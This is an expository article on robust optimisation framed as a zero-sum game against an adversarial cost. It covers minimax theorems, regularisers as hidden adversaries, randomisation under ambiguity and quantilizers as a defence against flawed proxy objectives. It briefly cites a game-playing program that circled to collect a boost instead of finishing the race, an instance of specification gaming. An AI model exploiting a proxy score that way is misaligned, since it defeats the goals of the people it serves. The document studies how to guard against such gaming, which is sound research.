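# Robust optimisation as a zero-sum game: safe strategies against an adversarial choice of cost

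## Background: zero-sum games, worst cases and penalties

Robust optimisation is a family of methods for making decisions when the objective, or the model behind it, may be wrong. These methods start from a range of possible errors in the estimate and choose the option whose worst result within that range is best, whereas ordinary optimisation maximises a single estimate. Mathematically, this is a zero-sum game in which one player picks the option, the other picks the error, and whatever the first gains the second loses. The second player is nearly always a fiction used to find the worst case.

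Sometimes the objective itself is uncertain. The agent then works with a *proxy objective* U, a function that scores every available action, while its designer wants it to maximise a *true objective* U*, which the agent does not know. Even if U and U* agree well over ordinary behaviour, the action that maximises U can score poorly on U*. For example, a program trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners ended up travelling in a small circle to hit a single boost and did not complete the race.

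An overstated score hurts an agent that maximises U only when it belongs to the top-ranked action. Suppose U scores action X at 10, Y at 8 and Z at 3, and overstates one of them by 6. If the overstated action is Y or Z, the agent takes X and gets the full 10. If it is X, the agent still takes X but gets only 4, when Y would have given it 8. Overstatements also help determine which action ranks first. If X had been scored correctly at 4, it would have ranked below Y.

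*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that selection alone is enough to produce the effect. A decision maker who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In one example, three options are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the highest of the three averages 0.85, all of it error. The decision maker is disappointed but no worse off, since the options are equally good. The error does harm when the options differ and it leads the decision maker to choose a worse one, as happened when X displaced Y. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which adjusts the estimates using a prior distribution over the true values. Someone who has no such prior but can bound the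 error can use a game instead.

### The template game

In a *zero-sum game*, the players' payoffs add up to zero, so a single number describes the outcome, which one player tries to maximise and the other to minimise. A *pure strategy* is a single fixed choice, and a *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution from which the player draws a choice. The worst case of a maximising player's strategy is the lowest expected payoff the opponent can force, and a *maximin strategy* is one with the highest worst case. A *saddle point* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, which in a zero-sum game is the same as a Nash equilibrium. The expected payoff at a saddle point is the *game value* v, which equals the worst-case payoff of a maximin strategy.

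In the game that robust agents play, the agent picks a probability distribution ξ over actions. The adversary picks a *cost* C, a function that subtracts some amount from the score of each action, and must take it from an *uncertainty set* of permitted costs. The payoff is the expectation of U − C when the action comes from ξ:

E_ξ[U − C] = the sum over actions a of ξ(a) · (U(a) − C(a))

and the agent solves

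max_ξ min_C E_ξ[U − C].

Because of the order of the two operations, the adversary can respond to the distribution ξ but not to the action the agent draws from it.

Suppose the adversary in the example with X, Y and Z can impose any non-negative costs that add up to at most 6. Equivalently, the average cost is at most 2 under a *base distribution* that gives each action probability one third. Such a limit on the average cost is called an *error budget*. With unequal weights, it leads to the quantilizer, an agent that samples from the better part of the base distribution. If the agent always takes X, the adversary puts all 6 on X and the agent scores 4. Always taking Y guarantees only 2. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin between X and Y, its expected score before costs is 9. The expected cost is at most 3 however the adversary divides the 6, so the agent is guaranteed an expected score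 of at least 6.

The agent cannot secure more than 6, because the adversary can place a cost of 4 on X and 2 on Y. X and Y are then worth 6 each and Z is worth 3, so no strategy earns more than 6. The coin toss and the cost (4, 2, 0) therefore form a saddle point with v = 6. The larger cost falls on the higher-scoring action, and the two actions that the agent uses are equally good after the costs are subtracted. This property is known as the *indifference condition*.

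Randomising raises the guarantee from 4 to 6, but 6 is an expectation. If the whole error is on X, a toss that lands on X still yields 4. The gain also depends on the error not depending on the result of the toss. This is safe to assume if the error is a mistake the designer made in advance, but not if an opponent can see the result before choosing the error. A saddle point exists in this example, but whether one exists in general depends on the shape of the two players' sets of choices.

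### Why the maximin value is a lower bound

The agent cares about U*, which does not appear in the game. The link is one assumption: the uncertainty set contains some cost C₀ that is at least as large as the true error, so that U(a) − U*(a) ≤ C₀(a) at every action a. Then for any distribution ξ,

E_ξ[U*] ≥ E_ξ[U − C₀], because U* is at least U − C₀ at every action;

E_ξ[U − C₀] ≥ min_C E_ξ[U − C], because C₀ is one of the costs in the set.

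If ξ is a maximin strategy, the last quantity is the maximin value, and the agent's expected true payoff is at least that.

The bound holds even if the error comes from carelessness, noise or missing data, because these two lines don't assume an opponent. They apply to every ξ with its own worst case, not only at equilibrium, so an agent that solves the game only approximately still has a guarantee, though a somewhat lower one. Underestimates are also harmless, because where U* exceeds U, the error is negative and any non-negative cost covers it.

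The guarantee depends entirely on the assumption about C₀. Suppose the true values of X, Y and Z are 0, 8 and 3. The error on X is then 10, which exceeds the budget of 6, and the agent that tosses its coin has an expected value of 4, less than the 6 it had calculated as its worst case. Doubling the budget to 12 would cover this case but lower the game value from 6 to 3. A larger uncertainty set makes the guarantee more likely to apply but lowers the value it guarantees.

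The bound also doesn't show how much better the agent could have done. If U is exactly right, the coin toss earns 9, while plain maximisation would have earned 10. If the true values are 4, 8 and 3, the coin toss earns 6, while an agent that knew U* would have earned 8.

### From a game to a penalty

The adversary has no influence on U, so its half of the problem separates:

min_C E_ξ[U − C] = E_ξ[U] − max_C E_ξ[C].

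The last term depends only on ξ, so we can write it as R(ξ). Once we have found R by solving the adversary's problem, we can leave the adversary out and have the agent maximise E_ξ[U] − R(ξ), the proxy minus a penalty. Penalties of this sort are called *regularisers*. In the example, the adversary does best by spending everything on the agent's most probable action, so R(ξ) is 6 times the highest probability in ξ and penalises the agent for concentrating probability on one action.

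| Agent's strategy | Expected score under U | Penalty | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Always Y | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| X or Y, one half each | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| X, Y or Z, one third each | 7 | 2 | 5 |

R is convex because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in ξ. Mixing two strategies therefore never produces a penalty above the average of their separate penalties, and often produces a smaller one. The size of the reduction depends on the set of costs the adversary can choose from. Randomisation helps when the adversary has to choose where to put the error, as it does when sharing out a total. If the adversary instead faced a separate limit for each action, say 6 on X, 1 on Y and 1 on Z, it would impose every cost in full whatever the agent did. The penalty would then be linear in ξ and hedging would gain nothing, so the agent would choose Y, which has the highest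 pessimistic score, 7.

The derivation also runs backwards, from a penalty to a game. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, start from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards a policy, that is, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Practitioners often subtract a convex penalty from the reward, for instance for departing from a reference policy. A standard result in convex analysis states that any such penalty, under mild technical conditions, equals the maximum over all costs C of E_ξ[C] minus a charge that depends on C alone. Put that expression in place of the penalty and the regularised objective becomes

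max_ξ min_C { E_ξ[U − C] + charge(C) }.

This adversary may choose any cost but incurs a penalty that depends on its choice. A fixed uncertainty set is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside.

Brekelmans and colleagues prove the matching guarantee that, for every altered reward within a certain robust set, the policy earns at least the value of the regularised objective under the original reward. Their robust set depends on the policy, unlike the fixed set in the template. People add regularisers for many reasons, including easier optimisation, but anyone who adds a convex one is also choosing which reward errors the agent will withstand, even if they haven't worked out which errors those are.

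### Where maximin choice comes from

The mathematics goes back to von Neumann's *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of games of strategy", 1928), which asks how a player should act when the result depends partly on other, equally self-interested players. Kjeldsen's *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (2001) follows his argument closely. With two players and pure strategies, the maximiser can secure the max-min payoff, and the minimiser can keep the payoff from exceeding the min-max value. If these two values differ, neither player has a settled best choice. In the example above, an agent without a coin can secure only 4, while the adversary cannot hold it below 6 if the agent moves second. Von Neumann let each player assign probabilities to the strategies and draw one from an urn. The expected payoff is then linear in each player's probabilities, and he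 proved that the two values are equal. Kjeldsen also records the long-standing complaint that the solution is too defensive, since it identifies the best a player can do in the worst case.

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) replaced von Neumann's real opponent with Nature. For example, a statistician has to decide whether to accept a lot of manufactured goods after inspecting a sample, without knowing what proportion of the whole lot is defective. Nature "chooses" the proportion and the statistician chooses a decision rule. The payoff is the risk, which is the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the cost of inspection. Wald's minimax rule minimises the highest risk, and is equivalent to the maximin rule with the sign of the payoff reversed. Wald acknowledged that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to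 behave as if it did, given that the statistician does not know Nature's choice.

Wald also cared about the game because, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax rule is the best rule for a statistician who holds one particular prior, which he called the least favourable. The pessimist therefore behaves like an expected-utility maximiser who holds that prior. In the three-action game, the cost (4, 2, 0) corresponds to this prior, since the coin toss is one of the best responses to it.

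Wald recommended a rule, and Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, asked which preferences amount to following such a rule. They consider a person who ranks acts, each of which assigns a lottery over outcomes to every possible state of the world. Besides the usual conditions of consistency and continuity, they impose two axioms. Uncertainty aversion requires that a person who is indifferent between two acts like a random mixture of them at least as much as either. Certainty-independence requires that the ranking of two acts stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same lottery in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when the person ranks acts by their minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. The adversary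 here picks a distribution, whereas the template's adversary picks a cost. Mass (2018) makes the game explicit in *Strategies under Strategic Uncertainty*, where the person plays a simultaneous zero-sum game against an "adverse nature" whose equilibrium strategy serves as the person's belief.

Comparing options by their minimum is a stronger step than requiring agreement across the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* defines a relation for each. One prefers an act only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior, and the other compares minimum expected utilities. When the set contains costs instead of priors, agreement ranks X above Z in the running example, because X is worth at least 4 whatever the adversary does and Z is worth at most 3. Comparing minima also ranks X against Y, which agreement cannot do, but it lets a single bad case decide the ranking.

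Gilboa and Schmeidler's set also differs from the one in the lower-bound proof because they derive it from a person's preferences, and their theorem does not require the true distribution to lie inside it. Someone can therefore satisfy every axiom and still do worse than the computed minimum. An agent that wants its maximin value to be a lower bound on its true payoff needs evidence from outside the game that the real error falls within the limits it has set.

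## When a saddle point exists

In the game with actions X, Y and Z, the highest payoff the agent can guarantee and the lowest limit the adversary can impose on that payoff are both 6. In other games the two can differ. We write f(ξ, C) for the payoff when the agent plays ξ and the adversary plays C. The *maximin*, max_ξ min_C f(ξ, C), is the payoff when the agent commits first and the adversary responds. The *minimax*, min_C max_ξ f(ξ, C), is the payoff when the adversary commits first and the agent responds.

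The maximin never exceeds the minimax. To see this, take any strategy ξ′ and any cost C′. Then

min_C f(ξ′, C) ≤ f(ξ′, C′) ≤ max_ξ f(ξ, C′).

The left side is what ξ′ guarantees the agent, and the right side is the ceiling that C′ imposes. Since no guarantee exceeds any ceiling, the highest guarantee can't exceed the lowest ceiling. This holds for any f and any options the players have, but equality needs further assumptions. A *minimax theorem* gives sufficient ones. A player with infinitely many options may be able to approach a best value without reaching it, in which case sup and inf replace max and min.

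### The theorems of von Neumann and Sion

Von Neumann proved that every zero-sum game has a saddle point in mixed strategies if each player has a finite list of pure strategies.

The adversary in a robust decision problem usually has infinitely many options, because a cost can be any number within the limits. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved a result that covers many such games. Suppose that the agent's set of strategies and the adversary's set of costs are both convex, and that at least one of them is compact. Suppose also that f is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in ξ, and quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in C. Then

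sup_ξ inf_C f(ξ, C) = inf_C sup_ξ f(ξ, C).

A set is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of its members. The probability distributions over a list of actions form a convex set, but the list itself does not.

The payoff is *quasi-concave* in ξ if, against any fixed cost, the strategies that earn at least a given amount form a convex set. A mixture of two strategies then never earns less than the worse of the two. The payoff is *quasi-convex* in C if, for any fixed strategy, an average of two costs never gives the agent more than the milder of the two would. A linear payoff has both properties.

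*Upper semicontinuity* in ξ means that the agent's payoff may jump up, but not down, at the limit of a sequence of strategies. *Lower semicontinuity* in C means that the payoff may jump down, but not up, at the limit of a sequence of costs. With both conditions, neither player loses by moving to a limit.

A set in a finite-dimensional space is *compact* if it is bounded and contains its boundary. A sequence of choices from such a set can't grow without limit or converge to a point outside it.

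Sion gave an example to show that semicontinuity is necessary. Each player names a number between 0 and 1. The payoff is 0 if the minimiser names 0 and the maximiser's number is below 1/2, or if the minimiser names 1 and the maximiser's number is 1/2 or more. Otherwise it is 1. Whoever moves second can secure the payoff they want, so the maximin is 0 and the minimax is 1, even though both sets are convex and compact and the payoff is quasi-concave for the maximiser and quasi-convex for the minimiser. Semicontinuity fails when the minimiser names 1, because the payoff is 1 for every maximiser's number below 1/2 and jumps down to 0 at 1/2 itself.

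The template payoff E_ξ[U − C] has no such jumps when there are finitely many actions. It is linear in ξ and in C, and the distributions over the actions form a convex, compact set, so the two values are equal for any convex uncertainty set, even an unbounded one.

*A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (Ben-David and Blais, 2020) gives the standard argument for when the players can attain those values. If the payoff is upper semicontinuous in ξ for each cost, then so is the worst case over all costs. An upper semicontinuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum. The agent therefore has a maximin strategy whenever its own set is compact, even if the uncertainty set is not convex and the two values differ. The same argument with the signs reversed gives the adversary a worst-case cost C* when the uncertainty set is compact.

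If both optima exist and the values agree, the two strategies form a saddle point. *Nash Equilibrium and Minimax Theorems via Variational Tools of Convex Analysis* (2024) contains the short proof. Let ξ* be a maximin strategy and let v be the common value. Then

v = min_C f(ξ*, C) ≤ f(ξ*, C*) ≤ max_ξ f(ξ, C*) = v,

so every term equals v. The adversary can't push the payoff below v while the agent plays ξ*, and the agent can't raise it above v while the adversary plays C*.

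A game can have equal values and still lack a saddle point. Suppose two actions, A and B, both score 0, and the adversary may impose any non-negative cost c on A and a cost of up to c/(1 + c) on B. This uncertainty set is convex but unbounded. If the agent gives A any positive probability, the adversary can make the expected loss arbitrarily large by raising c. The agent therefore always takes B, where the cost stays below 1, and its guarantee is −1. By raising c, the adversary can bring the agent's best payoff arbitrarily close to −1, but no cost in the set brings it to exactly −1. Both values are therefore −1, but there is no saddle point because the adversary has no optimal choice. The agent still has its optimal strategy and its guarantee.

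### Games in which a hypothesis fails

Suppose A and B again score 0 and the adversary has a total cost of 1 to divide between them. If the agent can't randomise, it picks one action, the adversary puts the whole cost there, and the payoff is −1. If the adversary has to commit first, it does best to put 1/2 on each action, which gives −1/2. These values differ because a set of two actions is not convex. Once the agent may use any probability distribution over A and B, it can toss a fair coin, and its expected loss is 1/2 however the adversary divides the cost. This raises the maximin to −1/2, equal to the minimax.

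The agent doesn't need a coin if it can blend the actions themselves. Suppose A and B are investments, and the agent bears each investment's cost in proportion to the share of its money that it puts there. An equal split then loses exactly 1/2 with no randomness. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann show in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty* that for any risk measure averse to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, there is a decision problem with a non-convex set of options in which a random decision is strictly better than every deterministic one. An agent that has to pick one whole action from a list has a non-convex set of options.

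Randomising doesn't always help when both players' options are unbounded. Suppose each player names a positive integer, and the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other, with no payment for a tie. Whatever distribution the agent uses, the probability that its number is at least n approaches zero as n grows, so the adversary can name a number large enough that the agent almost certainly loses. The agent's guarantee is therefore −1. Likewise, if the adversary commits first, the agent can win almost certainly, so the minimax is +1. The set of distributions over the positive integers is convex but not compact, because a sequence of distributions can shift its probability to ever larger numbers without converging to any distribution in the set.

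Limiting one player's choices is enough to close this gap, as Sion's theorem implies. If the agent may name only the numbers from 1 to 100, the adversary can name 101 and win regardless of who moves first, so both values are −1. The game then has a saddle point, but equal values do not ensure a useful guarantee, and here every strategy available to the agent guarantees the same −1.

In the remaining case, the uncertainty set is not convex. If the adversary in the example with A and B must put the total cost of 1 on a single action, its set contains only two costs, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The agent's coin toss still guarantees −1/2, and no strategy guarantees more. But if the adversary commits first, the agent takes the action without the cost and gets 0. The maximin is −1/2 and the minimax is 0, so no saddle point exists.

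The repair is to enlarge the uncertainty set to its *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of its members. In this case the hull contains every division of the unit between A and B. One might expect a larger set to lower the agent's guarantee, but with a linear payoff it doesn't. Let C be an average of permitted costs C₁, …, Cₙ with weights λ₁, …, λₙ. For any strategy ξ,

E_ξ[C] = λ₁E_ξ[C₁] + … + λₙE_ξ[Cₙ] ≤ the largest of E_ξ[C₁], …, E_ξ[Cₙ].

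An average of costs is never worse for the agent than the worst cost in it, so replacing the original set with its convex hull leaves the penalty R(ξ) = max_C E_ξ[C] unchanged. Every strategy's guarantee and the agent's best choice therefore also stay the same. Only the minimax changes, from 0 to −1/2 in the example, which restores the saddle point.

A designer who lists five possible errors can therefore let the adversary average them without lowering the guaranteed payoff, and the lower bound on the true payoff then holds for those averages too. But the equilibrium cost may be one that the designer never listed. In the example, the cost (1/2, 1/2) describes an adversary that tosses its own coin to decide which action to penalise, and is not itself a possible error.

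Replacing the adversary's set with its convex hull can lower the agent's guaranteed payoff if the payoff is not linear in the adversary's choice. For example, suppose the payoff is the square of a number that the adversary picks from {−1, 1}. The agent gets 1 in either case, but the hull also contains 0, which gives a payoff of 0. Ben-David and Blais prove more generally that the lowest payoff over a set equals the lowest over its hull when the payoff is quasi-concave in the adversary's choice. Sion's theorem requires quasi-convexity in that same choice, and a linear payoff satisfies both conditions.

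### Why the cost must come before the draw

All these values assume that the adversary knows the agent's distribution but not the action the agent draws. In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) likewise have the agent choose its policy before an imaginary adversary sets the costs. They conclude that the agent can protect itself by spreading its probability over many options.

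An adversary that sees the draw can choose a fresh cost for each action, and the agent's guarantee becomes

the sum over actions a of ξ(a) · min_C (U(a) − C(a)).

This is an average of the separate worst cases, so it can't exceed the best of them. In the game with X, Y and Z, those worst cases are 4, 2 and −3, so the agent can do no better than always taking X. It loses the 2 points it gained from the coin. It would also lose them if the adversary could predict the toss, for instance by learning the state of the agent's random number generator. Delage and colleagues explicitly assume that the randomising device is independent of all the uncertain factors in the problem.

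Decision theorists have disagreed about a version of this question since 1961, when Ellsberg described two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and the other holds 50 of each. A bet on a colour pays 1 if the ball drawn is that colour. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but would rather bet on the urn with the known ratio. Raiffa objected in the same year that tossing a coin removes the reason for this preference. If a bettor chooses red on heads and black on tails, the chance of having bet on whichever colour comes out of the unknown urn is one half, the same as with the known urn.

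Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, finds three problems with Raiffa's argument. Ellsberg's questions fix the colour in advance, so the person cannot choose it by tossing a coin. The person may also be unable to commit to the result, for example if the toss selects the colour they like slightly less. Finally, Raiffa assumes that one should value the toss separately for each colour of ball. One could equally value it for each side of the coin, and then heads leaves the person with a bet on red from the unknown urn, which is just as uncertain as before.

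Someone who ranks bets by their minimum expected payoff and thinks any ratio possible values a bet on either colour from the unknown urn at 0. The coin toss is worth 1/2 if they calculate by ball and 0 if they calculate by coin. In Saito's model, a number δ between 0 and 1 represents how far the person believes that randomising removes the uncertainty, and the toss is worth δ/2. Raiffa's argument assumes that δ is 1. Saito regards both ways of calculating as legitimate.

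In *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, Ke and Zhang (2020) connect the answer to how the unknown probabilities arise. In their model, the person believes that nature has chosen a set of probability distributions before she moves and will choose one distribution from that set afterwards. Randomising hedges against the earlier choice but not the later one. In the game with A and B, suppose the adversary places half a unit of cost before the draw and half a unit after it. A player who tosses a coin avoids the early cost half the time but always incurs the late one, so her expected loss is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. This lies between the loss of 1/2 when the adversary places the whole unit before the draw and the loss of 1 when it places the whole unit after.

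Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, go further and model a person who dislikes tossing the coin. In their example, someone who knows neither Athens nor Beijing chooses between betting on the temperature in one city or the other. Before the toss they have two uncertain temperatures to think about, and after it they still hold one uncertain bet. Part of the disagreement comes from the standard framework, which Gilboa and Schmeidler also used. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023) point out in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty* that the uncertain state in that framework resolves before the random draw. The order matters to someone who is averse to ambiguity, though not to someone who maximises expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom in favour of mixing therefore doesn't establish that a toss made before the state resolves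 has any value.

In experiments, researchers often pay subjects for one randomly selected decision out of several, and this selection can itself work as a hedge for a subject who treats the decisions as a single problem. Baillon and colleagues (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, estimate that about half of their ambiguity-averse subjects treated the decisions this way. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, report that many choices reflected an incomplete understanding of the problem, and that further clarification moved subjects towards ambiguity aversion.

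These results concern preferences, and an agent in the template game doesn't need most of them. As long as the error doesn't depend on the draw, the lower bound holds regardless of anyone's attitude to randomising. The problem of commitment still applies, though. If the agent also has a safe action S, which scores 5 and which the adversary can't penalise, the toss between X and Y still guarantees 6, which is better than S. But once the agent has drawn X, its worst case is 4, and once it has drawn Y, its worst case is 2, so an agent that recalculates after the toss will switch to S. Akita and Nakamura note that this kind of dynamic inconsistency can result from liking to randomise. To keep its guarantee of 6, the agent has to carry out whichever action it draws.

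### What the saddle point adds

The agent's guarantee holds whether or not a saddle point exists. A saddle point also provides a cost C*, which shows that the agent could not have secured more. For example, taking X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4 gives an expected score of 9.2 and a penalty of 3.6, so the guarantee is 5.6. The highest score that remains after subtracting any permitted cost from U is an upper bound on what any strategy can guarantee. The cost (5, 1, 0) leaves 5, 7 and 3, so no strategy guarantees more than 7. The cost (4, 2, 0) lowers the bound to 6, so the example strategy is at most 0.4 short of the best. At a saddle point the guarantee equals the upper bound, and anyone can confirm that a strategy is optimal by checking these two numbers.

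The indifference condition follows from the same comparison. Against C*, every action is worth at most v after the cost, and the average under ξ* is exactly v. If any action that ξ* uses with positive probability were worth less than v, the average would be below v, so all of these actions must be worth exactly v.

This often makes the game easy to solve. In the example, we can guess that the agent uses only X and Y. Then 10 − C(X) = 8 − C(Y) = v, and the two costs add up to 6, so v = 6 and the cost is (4, 2, 0). The adversary lowers the highest scores to a common level and stops when its budget runs out. Z scores only 3, below this level, so the guess was right.

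The agent's strategy also maximises the objective U − C*, just as Wald's minimax rule is best for the least favourable prior. But C* is not an estimate of the proxy's error. The adversary puts a cost of 4 on X because X has the highest score and the adversary gains most there, whether or not there is evidence that the proxy overstates X by 4.

A designer also can't give U − C* to an ordinary maximiser, because X and Y tie at 6 under that objective. The maximiser could choose X every time, which guarantees only 4 in the original game. The equilibrium requires equal probabilities because (4, 2, 0) must also be the adversary's best choice. If the agent favoured either action, the adversary would do better by moving its whole budget to that action.

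## The quantilizer: an adversary with a limited average cost

In the game with X, Y and Z, a unit of cost used up the same share of the adversary's budget whichever action it was assigned to. That is hard to justify when the designer knows much more about some actions than about others. For example, someone who has watched people do a task for years has a fair idea of how accurately the proxy scores common actions, but hardly any idea of how accurately it scores untried ones. The designer can account for this by limiting the average error under a base distribution ζ of ordinary behaviour. An error of a given size then uses up much more of the budget on a common action than on a rare one.

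The agent's best strategy against this adversary is a quantilizer. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015 as the solution to a constrained maximisation problem with no adversary. She gave a worst-case version in early 2016, and Vanessa Kosoy stated the zero-sum game in 2018. All three formulations lead to the same family of strategies, but the designer must supply different information for each.

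### Taylor's cost constraint

Taylor wanted an alternative to agents that maximise expected utility. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her 2016 workshop paper, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

Her agent has a proxy objective U, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a base distribution ζ, which might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. The agent ranks the actions by U and collects them from the top down until their total probability under ζ is q. It then draws one of them at random, in proportion to ζ. Each action above the cut-off therefore has probability ζ(a)/q, the action at the cut-off has the remaining probability, and the actions below it have none.

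Suppose that U gives ten actions the scores 1 to 10, one each, and that all ten are equally likely under ζ. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 plays the actions scored 7, 8, 9 and 10 with probability 1/4 each. With q = 0.25 it plays those scored 9 and 10 with probability 0.4 each and the one scored 8 with probability 0.2. With q = 1 it samples from ζ, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser of U over the actions that ζ can produce.

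No action is ever more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer's strategy ξ as it is under ζ. For any non-negative cost C, it follows that

E_ξ[C] = the sum over a of ξ(a) · C(a) ≤ (1/q) · the sum over a of ζ(a) · C(a) = E_ζ[C]/q.

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. We can apply these bounds without knowing the cost function C.

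Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score, E_ξ[U], of any strategy ξ that satisfies E_ξ[C] ≤ E_ζ[C]/q for every non-negative cost C. If ξ gave some action a more probability than ζ(a)/q, then a cost of 1/ζ(a) on that action and zero elsewhere would break this constraint, because its mean would be 1 under ζ and ξ(a)/ζ(a), which is more than 1/q, under ξ. The constraint therefore reduces to a cap of ζ(a)/q on the probability of each action. This cap is zero for actions that ζ never takes. To maximise the expected score under these caps, the agent does what a quantilizer does and gives the top action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next action, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

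The cost in this version can be something other than an error in U, such as the harm an action does compared with doing nothing, and it can be in different units from U.

### From the constraint to a game

In her 2016 version, Taylor assumed that the gap between U and U* has an average size of at most k under ζ, and looked for the strategy with the highest worst-case expectation of U*. An adversary that picks U* never sets it above U, because that would use up some of the allowed gap and help the agent. So it subtracts from U a non-negative cost whose mean under ζ is at most k.

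Taylor also let the agent do nothing, for a payoff of zero. If the agent acts with probability p, its guarantee is p times the guarantee of the strategy it uses when it acts. It should therefore always act if that strategy's guarantee is positive and never act if it is negative. When it acts, its best strategy is a quantilizer for some value of q.

Kosoy's game separates the size of the error from its distribution over actions:

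max_ξ min_C E_ξ[U − ηC], where C ≥ 0 and E_ζ[C] ≤ 1.

The adversary subtracts ηC(a) from the score of action a. The error budget η sets the average amount it can subtract under ζ, and C determines how that amount is distributed across actions.

To find the worst cost for a given ξ, write the expected cost in terms of the density ratio ξ(a)/ζ(a):

E_ξ[C] = the sum over a of ζ(a) · C(a) · ξ(a)/ζ(a).

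The weights ζ(a) · C(a) add up to at most 1, so this sum can't exceed the highest density ratio, max(ξ/ζ). The adversary reaches that limit with a cost of 1/ζ(a) on the action where the ratio is highest and zero elsewhere. The agent's guarantee is therefore

E_ξ[U] − η · max(ξ/ζ).

In the game with X, Y and Z, each action has a base probability of one third and η is 2, so the penalty is 2 · 3 = 6 times the highest probability in ξ, as before.

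If the agent gives any probability to an action that ζ never takes, the adversary can assign that action an unlimited cost without raising the average cost under ζ, so the agent has no guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) applies this to a continuum of actions, where every single action has a base probability of zero. Any agent that settles on one action can then lose an unlimited amount. This includes an agent that picks the action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human demonstrations, even though such an agent may look cautious.

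### The agent's best reply

Among strategies whose highest density ratio is at most 1/q, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score, by Taylor's argument. The agent therefore only has to choose q. Let u(s) be the score of the action at the top fraction s of the base distribution. In the ten-action example, u is 10 for s up to 0.1, 9 from there to 0.2, and so on. The guarantee of a q-quantilizer is

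g(q) = (1/q) · (∫₀^q u(s) ds − η),

and its derivative is (u(q) − g(q))/q. Lowering the cut-off slightly therefore raises the guarantee whenever the next action scores more than the guarantee the agent already has. The agent should keep adding actions until their scores fall to that level.

With η = 0.8, the ten-action example gives these results:

| Actions the agent plays, with equal probability | q | Expected score | Penalty | Guarantee |
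|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only (maximising) | 0.1 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.3 | 9 | 2.67 | 6.33 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 1 to 10 (imitating ζ) | 1 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 4.7 |

An agent that plays actions 8 to 10 has a guarantee of 6.33. Adding action 7 raises it to 6.5, but also adding action 6 would lower it.

Avoiding the top actions because they look the most suspicious lowers the agent's guarantee. If the agent plays 6 to 9 instead of 7 to 10, the density ratio is the same, so the penalty is still 2, but the expected score falls to 7.5 and the guarantee to 5.5. Dropping action 10 would make sense only if the designer had evidence that errors concentrate at the top, and the designer would then need a different uncertainty set.

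Another variation draws from every action whose score is within some margin of the maximum, but this does not limit the density ratio. If the actions within the margin have a total base probability of one in a thousand, the penalty is at least 1,000η.

### The adversary's costs

An adversary who commits first wants to push every action down to the lowest ceiling v that it can afford. To lower an action with score U(a) to v, it has to subtract max(U(a) − v, 0), so the average amount it subtracts under ζ is E_ζ[max(U − v, 0)]. This average rises as v falls, and the budget runs out when

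E_ζ[max(U − v, 0)] = η.

The cost that achieves this ceiling is

C*(a) = max(U(a) − v, 0)/η.

The agent's problem leads to the same equation. At the best q the guarantee g(q) equals some number v, and the agent has collected the actions that score above v. Multiplying g(q) = v by q and rearranging gives

∫₀^q (u(s) − v) ds = η,

and the left side is E_ζ[max(U − v, 0)]. The agent's highest guarantee therefore equals the adversary's lowest ceiling, so the quantilizer and C* form a saddle point and v is the game value.

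In the ten-action example, if v lies between 6 and 7, only actions 7 to 10 carry a cost. The equation then becomes (34 − 4v)/10 = 0.8, which gives v = 6.5, within the assumed range.

| Action | Cost C* | Amount the adversary subtracts, 0.8 · C* | Score after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.375 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 3.125 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 1.875 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 6 |

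The costs add up to 8, so their mean over the ten equally likely actions is 0.8, as the rules require. The four actions that the agent uses are all worth 6.5 after the cost, which is the indifference condition, and the other six are worth less, so no strategy can earn more than 6.5 against C*. The agent's highest density ratio is 2.5, so a permitted cost can lower its expected score of 8.5 by at most 0.8 · 2.5 = 2, to 6.5.

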